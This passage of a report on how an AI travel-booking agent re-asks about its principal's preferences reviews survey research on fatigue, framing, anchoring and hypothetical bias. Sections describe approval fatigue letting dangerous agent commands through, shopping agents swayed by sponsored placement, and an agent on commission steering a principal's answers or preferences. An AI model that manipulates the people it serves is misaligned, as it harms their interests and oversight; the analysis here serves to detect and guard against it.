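| A laptop choice made after the 20 tasks | 6 | Prediction got worse |
| A laptop choice made before the 20 tasks | 3 | Prediction got worse |

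Two rows have two numbers because DEEP estimates both a steady discount rate and an extra preference for immediate rewards. For habits, only the discount rate showed a clear pattern. In the fourth row, the model's average predicted probability for the laptop each person chose was 69%, compared with 17% for guessing. The change in what people looked at explained part of the later decline.

The extra answers made predictions worse only for other choice tasks. For habits and credit scores, they were useless but not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues point out that these outcomes depend on much besides patience, which could hide a small decline in accuracy. So the evidence that extra questions waste a principal's time is stronger than the evidence that they damage the agent's model.

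The researchers also caution that DEEP makes the options more similar in appeal as it learns, so later questions are harder and the answers may contain more errors. This added difficulty alone could explain some of the decline in the second study, and it matters for any agent using adaptive questions. The laptop questions weren't adaptive, but everyone saw them in the same order, so the peak at question six could partly reflect which questions came later.

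The shortcuts people take when answering can also be ones they use in real decisions. Li and colleagues give the example of a shopper who eventually buys the organic version of anything if it costs less than 50% more. A principal who flies the same route every week probably has a similar rule, so their later answers may predict the next booking better than their first ones.

### Surveys in which thirty tasks did little harm

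Political surveys suggest a much higher limit. In one set of experiments, 4,921 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, each chose between two hypothetical presidential candidates 30 times. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first task, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 19 points to 15 and then 14. Most of the decline came right after the first task. The effects were similarly stable in a separate sample of 1,613 people.

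These results are compatible with the laptop study because they measure something different. The 23 points are an average over thousands of people, and an average can stay the same while individuals change. Suppose two travellers start by weighing price and time equally. By the tenth question, one looks only at price and the other only at time. On average they still weigh the two equally, but a model fitted to either one's later answers will predict that person's bookings badly. Some shortcuts also preserve the effect that the survey measures. For example, a respondent who starts reading only the candidate's party keeps the party effect high.

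The political experiments also compared answers within one questionnaire and didn't test whether a respondent's thirtieth answer helped predict what that person did elsewhere. An agent needs to predict one principal's behaviour, so the laptop and patience studies are more relevant, though 70 people are too few to pinpoint the best number of questions. A survey team that wants averages can reasonably ask 20 or 30 questions, but it doesn't follow that an agent can.

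### Learning and tiredness

Many researchers have assumed that long questionnaires produce careless answers, often citing a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly in which response error rose over as many as 16 choices. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, note that this evidence came from a single data set. The other studies they reviewed had mixed results. In several, answers became more consistent over the first six to ten choices and less consistent afterwards. In another, the sixteenth and last answer was the most reliable.

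They then analysed five travel surveys from four countries, in which each person completed 8 to 16 tasks in random order. Response error did not generally rise in any of the surveys, and it fell in some. Allowing for these changes made almost no difference to the estimated value of travel time or other attributes.

However, a fall in response error doesn't always mean that people are answering better. As in the kidney studies, people who concentrate on fewer attributes as they answer more questions may be learning or tiring. Hess and colleagues found that people became more sensitive to cost in several of their samples, which fits either explanation.

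The first answer can be a poor one too. In the Danish survey, 1,725 people who weren't commuting tended so strongly to pick the option on the left in their first task that travel time had no statistically significant effect on their choices. The tendency then faded quickly. If an agent asks only one question, it should vary which flight appears on the left and give the first answer from a new principal less weight.

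Analysts can also mistake differences between people for learning or fatigue. *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) shows that the apparent size of these effects depends on how the model handles such differences. The working-paper version, based on a survey about Polish forests, adds that the problem is worse when the analysis uses few choice tasks. In one field study, most respondents had stable preferences and error rates throughout, and nearly all the others both learned and tired. A question limit set for the average person may therefore be too low for some principals and too high for others.

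Market researchers have deliberately looked for the point at which too many questions make people's answers worse. Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a conference talk by Carl Johan Ekstromer of the research company SKIM, describes three studies with 32 tasks each. The studies measured fatigue by asking people how tired they were, inserting trap questions and checking how well a model fitted their answers. They found some fatigue, but the talk concludes that it has limited implications for practitioners. Like the political surveys, these studies show that people can keep answering, which is only part of what an agent needs to know.

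### Fewer questions with more in each

An agent that can ask only a few questions might put more attributes into each one. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, tested how many attributes researchers can include. They first identified filler attributes that people didn't associate with the main ones, so that adding them wouldn't change what the main ones implied. Then they randomly varied how many fillers each respondent saw.

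When people chose between Senate candidates, adding up to 35 mostly irrelevant filler attributes, such as the name of a famous relative, modestly weakened the measured effects. On Mechanical Turk, the effect of sharing a candidate's party was 20 points without fillers and never fell below 15 with them. Fillers weakened the effects more in a 3,307-person study of hotel rooms, where they were things a guest might care about, such as the material in the pillows.

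| Filler attributes | Effect of an ocean view on the chance of choosing a room |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 points |
| 6 | 14.1 points |
| 18 | 8.2 points |

Even someone who reads everything will base their choice on the view less often if the pillows also differ. But Bansak and colleagues saw a similar decline when people rated each room separately, so inattention probably explains some of the decline.

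Most flight details matter to somebody, so they are more like pillows than famous relatives. This is another reason to keep the other details the same when the agent is unsure only about the weights on time and money. If it wants to learn about six attributes, several questions that each vary a few of them are safer than one that varies all six.

### What approval requests show

People already answer long series of questions from AI agents, mostly requests for permission. Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

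Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

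An agent that asks "Shall I book flight B?" before every trip is in a similar position. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B doesn't suit the principal. Suppose also that the principal always approves suitable flights and catches unsuitable ones as often as the testers caught dangerous commands.

| How the principal answers | Chance that B is unsuitable after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Catches 17% of unsuitable flights | 8.4% |
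| Catches 5% of unsuitable flights | 9.5% |
| Considers the question and errs 15% of the time in either direction | 1.9% |

The agent learns almost nothing from a habitual "yes". If it counted two such approvals as considered answers, it would be more than 99% sure that B was right. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They reach the same conclusion about permissions, recommending that tools not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. Similarly, a "no" to an evening flight could apply to that flight or to all evening flights, and a booking agent can ask a follow-up question to find out which.

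Some people turn the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and linked 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80, the actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users chose because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. All of these reports describe cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is. Still, a principal who silences an agent's requests because most are pointless will also miss any request about a real change in preferences.

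Experienced users still supervise their agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both cite data from Claude Code in which experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A booking agent can learn more from an interruption than from an approval because the principal has noticed something and decided to act. An interruption also uses none of the question budget. An agent that makes interrupting easy can therefore ask fewer questions, though it will still miss mistakes that the principal doesn't notice.

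### One batch or several short ones

An agent that works for someone for months can spread its questions over several sittings. In the invented example at the start of this section, asking 12 questions in one sitting gives a total error of about $25. Four sittings of three questions each give an error of about $12, provided the shortcut disappears between sittings.

It is uncertain whether the effect does disappear. Li and colleagues suggest breaks, filler questions and changes of format as remedies, but didn't test how long a break would need to be. In their first study, some people switched from days to hours between the two sets of questions, with no break. They kept relying more and more on comparing single attributes, so a small change in the display may not be enough.

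Spreading out the questions also means that some answers are older when the agent uses them. If the agent asks three questions a month and discounts old answers by 10% a month, the 12 answers it has by the fourth month are worth about ten fresh ones, which is a small loss compared with the possible gain.

The best time to ask is usually when the principal already has a trip to plan, because the fares are real and an answer can improve that booking as well as the model. People seem to prefer this timing for approvals. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's actions during a task rather than all at the end. But that experiment was about checking work, and a question about layovers would be less welcome in the middle of an unrelated task.

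A batch is sometimes better. If the principal has just changed jobs and has five trips to book this week, spreading the questions over four months would be too slow. A batch also interrupts the principal only once, and they have to learn the layout only once. If the agent asks one question every two months, each could have the problems of a first question, including a bias towards the option on the left. The agent can reduce this problem by giving its questions the same layout as ordinary flight options.

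### A practical budget

Response error sets the minimum number of questions. After a reversal, an agent usually needs about two consistent new answers to be reasonably sure which option the principal now prefers. If two trade-offs are in doubt, the agent therefore needs to ask four questions, or five if it also asks an open question about what has changed.

In the studies by Li and colleagues, which set the upper limit, prediction stopped improving after three to ten questions, most often after six or seven. The participants had given no earlier answers, whereas an agent repairing a model has a year of bookings and only a few uncertain weights, so it should run out of useful questions sooner. A reasonable range is therefore two to six questions in one sitting, with fewer when the uncertainty is small.

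| Situation | Questions in one sitting |
|---|---|
| No sign of a change | None, or one with a booking every few months |
| One doubtful trade-off before a booking | One or two |
| A cancelled booking with no clear cause | One open question, then two or three choices |
| A new baby or job, with several weights in doubt | Up to six, with the rest spread over later bookings |

These numbers are a judgment based on surveys and the flight example, and they haven't been tested for AI agents. They are maximums, since the first answer may settle the booking. Approval requests also take up the user's attention, so an agent that asks for confirmation of every lunch order can ask fewer questions that could improve its model of the user's preferences.

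The agent can also watch for signs that it has asked enough. If the principal has picked the shorter flight five times in a row, the agent can offer a flight that is ten minutes shorter but costs $400 more. Choosing it would suggest that the principal is following a rule and no longer reading the fares, so the agent should stop asking and give the last few answers less weight.

For a more systematic check, Li and colleagues recommend fitting the model to the first question, then the first two, and so on, to see which version predicts real behaviour best. One principal makes too few bookings for this to work reliably, but a developer whose agent serves thousands of people could pool their results, find the number of questions after which predictions level off, and use it as the starting limit for each new principal.

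## How wording, order and defaults move the answer

Researchers running a large survey can guard against the effects of wording by telling half the respondents that a flight is on time 95% of the time and the other half that it is late 5% of the time, then averaging the two groups' answers or measuring the difference. An agent that asks one principal two to six questions usually words each one only one way, so any effect of that wording stays in the agent's estimate.

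Collecting more answers doesn't correct a bias caused by the wording if the wording stays the same. If the wording makes travel time count 18% more, a principal who values an hour at $40 will answer as if it were worth about $47, and the agent will grow more certain of that figure with every reply. The replies will also be consistent, so the agent will see no sign of response error.

Suppose the agent thinks its principal is equally likely to value an hour at $40 or $80, and offers to save five hours for $300. A principal who values an hour at $40 accepts 27% of the time. If the wording makes time count 45% more, the acceptance rate rises to 48%, but the agent still treats each acceptance as favoring $80 by almost three to one. After three acceptances of similar offers, it is 95% sure of $80. The wording effect raises the share of principals who value an hour at $40 but are misjudged this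 way from 2% to 11%.

An adaptive agent raises the price after an acceptance. This gives some protection against distorted answers, because people refuse a higher price more readily. But seeing a high price can also raise what people say they would pay, so one distorted answer can lead to a question that distorts the next answer.

### Gains, losses and time spans

Attribute framing means describing the same fact in a favourable or an unfavourable way. *Extending decision making competence to special populations* gives the example of ground beef described as 85% lean or as 15% fat. The usual explanation is that people give a loss more weight than an equal gain, so an attribute matters more when the wording draws attention to the bad outcome.

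Quaife and Chiandet (2025), in *You've Been Framed*, measured the effect of wording in a choice experiment with 752 women. Each woman made eight choices between two contraceptives that differed in effectiveness, how often to take them and whether they contained hormones. Some women read that 95% of users would not become pregnant in a year, and others read that 5% would. Each percentage point of effectiveness had 18% more weight in the choices of women who read the negative wording.

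A percentage point of effectiveness also counted 10% less when the figures covered three years instead of one, even though 95% over one year is equivalent to 86% over three. The women may have cared less about later benefits or found the longer period less relevant. The two wording groups' direct rankings of the three attributes didn't differ significantly. Direct questions may therefore be less sensitive to framing, though a ranking of three attributes is too coarse to reveal an 18% shift.

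A booking agent can state the same fact as "B is five hours shorter" or "A is five hours longer." If it used the first wording in March and the second in September, the change in wording alone could make the value of an hour appear to rise from $40 to $47. The agent should therefore repeat its old wording when checking whether a preference has changed, because a constant bias cancels out of the comparison. It should vary the wording when estimating what an hour is worth.

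### The first price on the screen

Anchoring occurs when a number people have just seen pulls the next number they give toward it. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible, usually stopping too soon. Another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it.

Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, ran three experiments in Warsaw, with 218 students and about 1,600 visits by shoppers. They asked each participant whether they would buy a product at a given price, low for some (10 or 20 zloty) and high for others (60 or 80), and then asked for the most they would pay. For some participants the answer had no consequences. Others could end up buying the product at a randomly drawn price if their maximum was at least that high, so it was in their interest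 to answer truthfully.

| Product | Hypothetical, low anchor | Hypothetical, high anchor | Real, low anchor | Real, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher for a portrait | 82 | 98 | 30 | 29 |
| Painted mug | 34 | 49 | 15 | 16 |
| Flavoured honey | 28 | 41 | 16 | 18 |

The high anchor raised the average hypothetical maximum by 20% for the voucher, 45% for the mug and 48% for the honey. When people might have to pay, it made a significant difference only for the honey, where it added 14%. (The gap between hypothetical and real amounts is a separate problem.)

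The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For the voucher, anchoring did not differ significantly between the hypothetical and real conditions. In an earlier study of mascara, the same researchers found no anchoring even in hypothetical answers. Other experiments have found that payment doesn't reduce anchoring when people estimate facts. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk suggest that people already try to get factual questions right, but have little reason to make an effort over an imaginary purchase.

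An agent that asks "Would you pay $600 to save ten hours?" and then "What's the most you would pay?" uses the same format as these experiments. It can reduce the risk of anchoring the answer to $600 by asking for the maximum first, or by asking about a trip the principal is about to pay for. Anchoring may also be weaker for frequent flyers, since a meta-analysis cited by Brzozowicz and Krawczyk found a weaker effect for familiar goods.

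### Order in the question and in the reply

Order can affect what the principal reads. In the eye-tracking study of laptop choices, people skipped more of the information as the questions went on. If a principal tends to skip the bottom rows of the table, an agent that always puts layovers there will conclude that layovers don't matter much.

Order can also affect how the agent interprets a reply. In *CAVEAT*, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol shopping requests with two preferences of equal weight, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life. They ran each of five tasks ten times with each order. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. When explaining its choices, it said the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first.

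If a principal replies "I want something cheaper and shorter", the agent could give more weight to money, while "shorter and cheaper" could lead it to give more weight to time. Its next question would then build on a priority the principal never expressed. One easy check is to interpret the reply twice, with the wishes in opposite orders, and to ask which matters more only if the two interpretations differ.

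The order in which a booking site lists flights can also affect which ones the agent asks about. When Li and colleagues moved a worse product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, a shopping agent bought it in 48 of 60 runs, up from none. The agent had already visited that product in 45 of 60 runs before the move, so the new position changed how the agent judged the product as well as whether the agent saw it. An agent that builds its questions from the first page of a booking site may ask its principal only about flights the site is promoting.

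### A third flight, or "keep as now"

In the logit model, adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the chances of choosing the first two. Real choices often break this rule. Suppose the agent offers flight A ($300 and 10 hours) and flight B ($500 and 5 hours), then adds flight C ($550 and 5 hours). Nobody has a reason to choose C, but it can make B look like a bargain. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect.

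If C raises B's share from 50% to 60% and A gets the rest, an agent using the logit model will infer that an hour is worth $48 instead of $40. Removing dominated flights prevents this. Showing only two flights avoids the problem altogether, but a choice from two flights reveals fewer comparisons than a choice from three.

A "keep as now" option has a different effect, because the principal can accept it without comparing anything. *Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016) describes one mechanism, in which people think of arguments for the default first, and then of fewer arguments for the alternative. It also cites two surveys in which most respondents who were reminded of a wrong earlier answer didn't correct it.

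An agent with an outdated model of the principal's preferences risks the same result when it asks the principal to confirm its settings. Software agents themselves seem less susceptible to defaults than to ranking. In *CAVEAT*, sponsored placement lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of optimal purchases by 37 percentage points. Five other sales techniques, including preselected add-ons and bundles, each lowered it by 10 points or less.

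### Mentioning the old preference

When an agent asks again about a preference that has changed, it can refer to the earlier preference, which creates a framing problem that a first interview doesn't have. "You used to prefer the cheaper flight" may encourage the principal to stay consistent, while "It seems you've changed" may encourage them to report a change. Researchers have tested similar wordings in panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, but mostly in questions about facts such as employment and income.

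Jäckle and Eckman reminded people of their previous answer, then asked either "Is this still the case?" or "Has this changed?" Among 1,299 people in Britain, the odds of reporting a change were almost three times as high with the second wording. Some who reported a change gave the same answer as the year before when asked a follow-up question, and once the researchers allowed for that, the odds were 1.5 times as high. In a second British experiment, the difference was no longer significant after the follow-up question. In a German telephone survey of 1,325 people, "Has this changed?" produced fewer reports of change than "Is this still the case?"

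*The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors* (Al Baghal, 2016) found that asking "Has this changed?" increased initial reports of change in face-to-face interviews but not in web surveys. A booking agent that asks in writing is more like a web survey.

The evidence that reminders encourage consistency is stronger. In the German survey, people reported the most change when they answered the original question again without a reminder. Some of that change was false. Among people whose official records showed the same status in both years, those who got either of the two yes-or-no reminders were more accurate than those who got none. Of all the answers the researchers could check, 85% matched the records, with no significant difference between wordings. Jäckle and Eckman recommend the wording "Is that still the case?"

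That recommendation may not apply to preferences, because no record can confirm what an hour is worth to someone in the way an employment record can confirm a job. Al Baghal notes that wording generally affects answers about attitudes more than answers about facts, because people often form an attitude only when someone asks about it.

The agent should at least interpret the answer differently depending on the wording. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that a preference has changed and asks "Is that still right?" Suppose also that principals report a change 10% of the time when their preference hasn't changed and 85% of the time when it has. A reported change raises the chance of a real one to 49%. If asking "Has that changed?" instead triples the odds of such a report in both groups, the same report raises the chance to only 30%.

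Asking people how much they have changed can lead them to exaggerate the change. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) discusses a 2017 poll in which 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Graham and Coppock argue that many of these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. Their experiments show that people exaggerate less if they can first state their current opinion. In the same way, a parent who has always hated long flights might answer yes to "Has the baby made you care more about flight time?"

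Graham and Coppock instead ask people for their current opinion, then for what it would have been without the event. In a survey about the impeachment of Donald Trump, 72% of people gave the same answer to both questions. When checked against randomised experiments, this format was more accurate than asking about change directly, but people still sometimes misjudged what they would have thought. People also tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were.

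An agent that kept the principal's old answer can offer a new choice without a reminder and compare the answers itself, so it doesn't need to rely on the principal's memory. If the answers conflict, it can ask, "In March you chose the cheaper flight. Do you still prefer that, or has it changed?" Survey researchers call this reactive dependent interviewing. It adds a question only after a conflict, and the balanced wording gives both replies equal prominence.

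### When the agent gains from the answer

The distortions described so far are accidental, but an agent has a reason to prefer some answers if it earns commission on expensive tickets or if its developer trains it to get high satisfaction ratings.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one example, an assistant can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first step at −100 but, once converted, would rate each further step of conspiracy content at +100. An assistant that maximises Bob's total rating, with each step judged by his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

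Relying only on the original preferences is also risky, because the system may hold people to wishes they would otherwise have outgrown. Asking again at intervals may not fix this, because someone whose preferences the agent has already shaped may sincerely restate them. For example, a principal whose agent has shown only expensive, fast flights for a year could honestly report valuing an hour at $80.

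Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Their strictest rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as no help from the system. In several of their examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

Steering through questions is a narrower problem that a developer can test for. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can end up in banking, the easier career to succeed in, by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change what it expects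 to learn on average.

The flight agent that thinks the principal's time is equally likely to be worth $40 or $80 an hour has an average estimate of $60. If its model of the principal's answers is right, a question about saving five hours for $300 will move the estimate to $69 or $51 with equal probability, so the expected estimate stays at $60. If the wording makes time count 45% more and the agent's update ignores this, the expected estimate rises to $64. An agent on commission could choose such wording to raise the estimate. A developer could detect this by randomly assigning wordings to thousands of principals and comparing the average change in the estimate for each wording.

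Passing this test doesn't rule out all manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent should try to make White or Black win at chess, and which side it will play. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the swap lets the agent score by losing on purpose. A stronger condition requires the learned goal to depend only on facts outside the agent's control. One way to approach this is to estimate what the agent would have learned by following a fixed policy, such as asking every principal in a standard wording.

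### What the remedies cost

Most of the remedies take none of the principal's time, so a tight question budget is no reason to skip them.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate the order of flights and attributes | Order effects | None |
| Show plain fares and hours for each flight | Gain and loss wording | None |
| Ask first without a reminder | Pull towards the old answer | One, if the answers conflict |
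| Repeat a question in the opposite wording | Any wording effect on that trade-off | One per trade-off |
| Separate the question writer from the system that benefits | Steering by the agent | None |

Randomised order works well in large surveys, but with three questions there is a 25% chance that the cheaper flight appears on the same side every time. Alternating the sides is better for one principal.

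Plain figures such as "$300, 10 hours" and "$500, 5 hours" avoid describing either flight as a gain or a loss. Probabilities are harder to present neutrally. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, with or without mortality rates, chose surgery more often than people who saw only mortality rates. Showing both wordings therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral question. People can also disagree about which words are neutral. Participants interviewed for *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* had mixed views on whether a survey should use "passing away" or "dying".

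A mirrored repeat, which asks the same thing in the opposite wording, adds more questions than any other remedy. It doubles the number needed for each trade-off, so an agent with two trade-offs in doubt would need four questions to ask about each once in both wordings. A single mismatch is also weak evidence, because about a quarter of repeated choices disagree even when the wording stays the same. The agent should save the repeat for a decision with a lot at stake. It can spread the two versions over separate bookings, as *Extending decision making competence to special populations* did over two sessions, but the preference may change in between.

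The developer, not the principal, would have to separate the question writer from the system that benefits. The writer could see the doubtful weights and the available fares but not the commissions, and fill in a fixed template. Nobody has tested this on re-elicitation. The closest evidence comes from *CAVEAT*, which tested a procedure that makes a shopping agent settle the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. The procedure raised optimal purchases by GPT-5.6 Sol from 0% to 80% on the largest catalogue, but the smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% on an easier set of tasks.

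A template controls only the wording of questions. An agent that earns commission could still ask only about trade-offs where it expects a profitable answer, or stop asking as soon as it gets one. The developer should therefore also prevent the agent from choosing the questions or deciding when to stop.

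## Whether hypothetical answers predict real decisions

People can give misleading answers even to a neutrally worded question if nothing depends on their reply. In the Warsaw anchoring experiments, people offered more than twice as much for a portrait voucher when the purchase was hypothetical as when they might have to buy it. Economists call this difference between hypothetical and real choices "hypothetical bias".

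How serious the bias is depends on what researchers compare, and the same answers can pass one test and fail another. Some researchers compare the total amount people say they would pay for something with what they really pay. Others compare trade-offs, such as how much people value an hour, or check whether a person's answers predict what that person later does.

For example, a principal might say they would pay up to $400 for a weekend trip but actually pay no more than $300. In the logit model, the hypothetical question has added 1.0 to the appeal of going at all. At a fare of $350, the principal would say yes 62% of the time but go only 38% of the time. If the trip is settled and the agent asks only which flight to take, the extra 1.0 applies to both flights and cancels out, so an hour is still worth $40. The agent could therefore be wrong about whether the principal wants to travel and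 still pick the right flight.

### How much people overstate what they would pay

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that measured willingness to pay in the same way with and without real payment. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. The mean ratio was higher, at 2.60, because the ten highest ratios averaged 10.3. The other 73 averaged 1.54. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

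An agent can't correct an answer by dividing it by 1.35, because the ratios of stated to actual value ranged from 0.76 to 25 and rose with the stated value. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no bias for a stated value of $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Part of this rise may be an artifact, since exaggerating an answer also makes it larger. Half of the stated values were below about $7 and none was above $301, so the pattern is weak evidence for the size of the bias on a $500 flight.

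The bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they named an amount, which is the more useful finding for an agent. The researchers suggest that seeing explicit alternatives encourages people to think about what they would give up. "Flight A or flight B?" should therefore give a more realistic answer than "What's the most you would pay for flight B?"

### Trade-offs are often more reliable

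The first part of the two-part review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* gathers evidence on choice tasks from several fields. Many of the studies found bias in total willingness to pay and in how often people opted in, but not in the trade-offs between attributes once the researchers had allowed for differences in scale. Significant bias was common in consumer and transport research, the two fields closest to flight booking, while health studies often found negligible bias and environmental studies had mixed results.

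In transport, the error can also run in the opposite direction. In the second part of their review, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues quote a 2019 paper's statement that most studies find a substantially lower value of travel time in surveys than in real trips. An agent could mistake this gap for drift. If a principal's bookings imply that they value their time at $60 an hour and their answers to hypothetical questions imply $40, an agent that compares last year's bookings with this year's answers will conclude that the principal now values time a third less.

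A Japanese study offers one of the clearest cases of hypothetical and real choices agreeing on a trade-off. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, Aoki and Akai (2022) asked people to choose among three mandarin oranges that differed in price (25 to 45 yen) and carbon footprint (20 to 40 grams). One group chose real oranges in a laboratory and paid for them. The others chose from photographs and paid nothing.

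| Group | People | Value of one gram less carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, real purchases | 104 | 0.53 yen |
| Laboratory, hypothetical | 212 | 0.52 yen |
| Online, hypothetical | 500 | 0.54 yen |
| Online, hypothetical, with a warning about bias | 500 | 0.58 yen |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But everyone had to pick an orange, so the experiment couldn't detect people who say they would buy one and then don't. The laboratory data are also from 2012 and the online data from 2016, so the groups differed in more than whether the choice was real.

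Other food studies were less reassuring. Aoki and Akai list experiments with organic tomatoes, fair-trade tea and sandwich ham in which people overstated what a single attribute was worth to them. In an experiment with beef steaks, people overstated the total but not the value of any attribute, as in the weekend-trip example. Trade-offs are therefore safer than totals, but an agent can't assume they are unbiased.

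The "real" choices in these comparisons are often part of an experiment. According to Haghani and colleagues, 39 studies compared hypothetical choices with choices that had at least some consequences in an experiment. Only seven used everyday choices by people who didn't know researchers were observing them. A booking agent has better evidence than most of these studies, because its principal's past choices were for real trips.

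### Predicting what one person will do

Health researchers have tested whether choice experiments predict who will take up a vaccine, a test or a treatment. They report the model's sensitivity, which is the share of people who actually opted in whose choice it predicted correctly, and its specificity, which is the corresponding share of people who declined.

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies with 844 observations. The models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who actually said yes (sensitivity) but only 34% of those who actually declined (specificity). *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies and found a similar sensitivity of 89% and a higher specificity of 52%, with a margin of error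 from 32% to 72% for the specificity.

With high sensitivity and low specificity, the models predict too many yeses. The table shows how many people out of 100 would opt in according to the models, for different numbers who actually do, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| People who really opt in | Predicted with the 2018 rates | Predicted with the 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 83 | 79 |
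| 50 | 77 | 69 |
| 20 | 70 | 56 |

The excess of predicted yeses is largest when few people really opt in. If only 20 in 100 do, a predicted yes is right about a quarter of the time with the 2018 rates and a third of the time with the 2025 rates. A predicted no is right more than 90% of the time. So if an agent asks "Would you use an airport lounge if I booked one?" and few travellers similar to its principal use them, it should trust a no much more than a yes.

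Exaggerated answers may not be the only cause of the low specificity. A model that can't distinguish people who opt in from those who don't will predict the majority choice for everyone. If most people opt in, its sensitivity will be 100% and its specificity zero, even if everyone answered truthfully. The models in the 2018 analysis were right 75% of the time. The reported rates imply that about three quarters of the people actually opted in, so predicting that everyone would opt in would have been about as accurate.

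Quaife and colleagues also warn that several studies followed up only some of their respondents. If people who had opted in were easier to find, the results overstate how accurate the predictions were. Zhang and colleagues found higher specificity in clinical settings, and in models that let the appeal of opting out vary from person to person. An agent can similarly keep a separate estimate of how readily its principal says no.

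### Why answers change when nothing is at stake

Haghani and colleagues describe several causes of hypothetical bias, some of which affect an agent more than others. If an answer has no consequences, people have little reason to think hard or to check their budget. A principal who is asked between meetings about a hypothetical $600 fare may do neither.

People may also answer strategically. A driver who opposes a planned toll road might claim they would never pay to use it. Principals have less reason to mislead an agent that works for them, but a principal who expects the agent to spend up to any limit it is given might understate that limit. Some people give the answer that sounds admirable. A principal might say they would pay more for a flight with lower emissions, then consistently book the cheapest flight.

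The last cause is the hot-cold empathy gap, psychologists' term for the difficulty of predicting one's own choices in a different state of mind. A principal sitting at a desk may underestimate how much they will hate a midnight layover with a baby. Asking about a real booking only partly solves this, because the principal also makes real bookings at a desk, weeks before the layover. To learn how the layover felt, the agent would have to ask after the trip.

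### Making answers count

Incentive alignment gives people a reason to answer truthfully by attaching real consequences to their answers. Ding, Grewal and Liechty introduced it to conjoint analysis in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (2005), with an experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Diners chose between dinner specials, and in the incentive-aligned version their choices were binding. Researchers usually draw one of each person's choices at random and carry it out. Since any choice might be selected, people have a reason to treat each one as real.

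The researchers then used the answers to predict which of 20 meals each diner would choose, if any. Their predictions were right for 48% of diners whose choices had been real and 26% of those whose choices had been hypothetical. In a second experiment with 30 snack combinations, the figures were 18% and 13%. Each group had only about 30 people. Most later experiments by other researchers also found that real choices improved predictions, but some did not. In a film streaming experiment with three options, predictions were right about 90% of the time with or without incentives.

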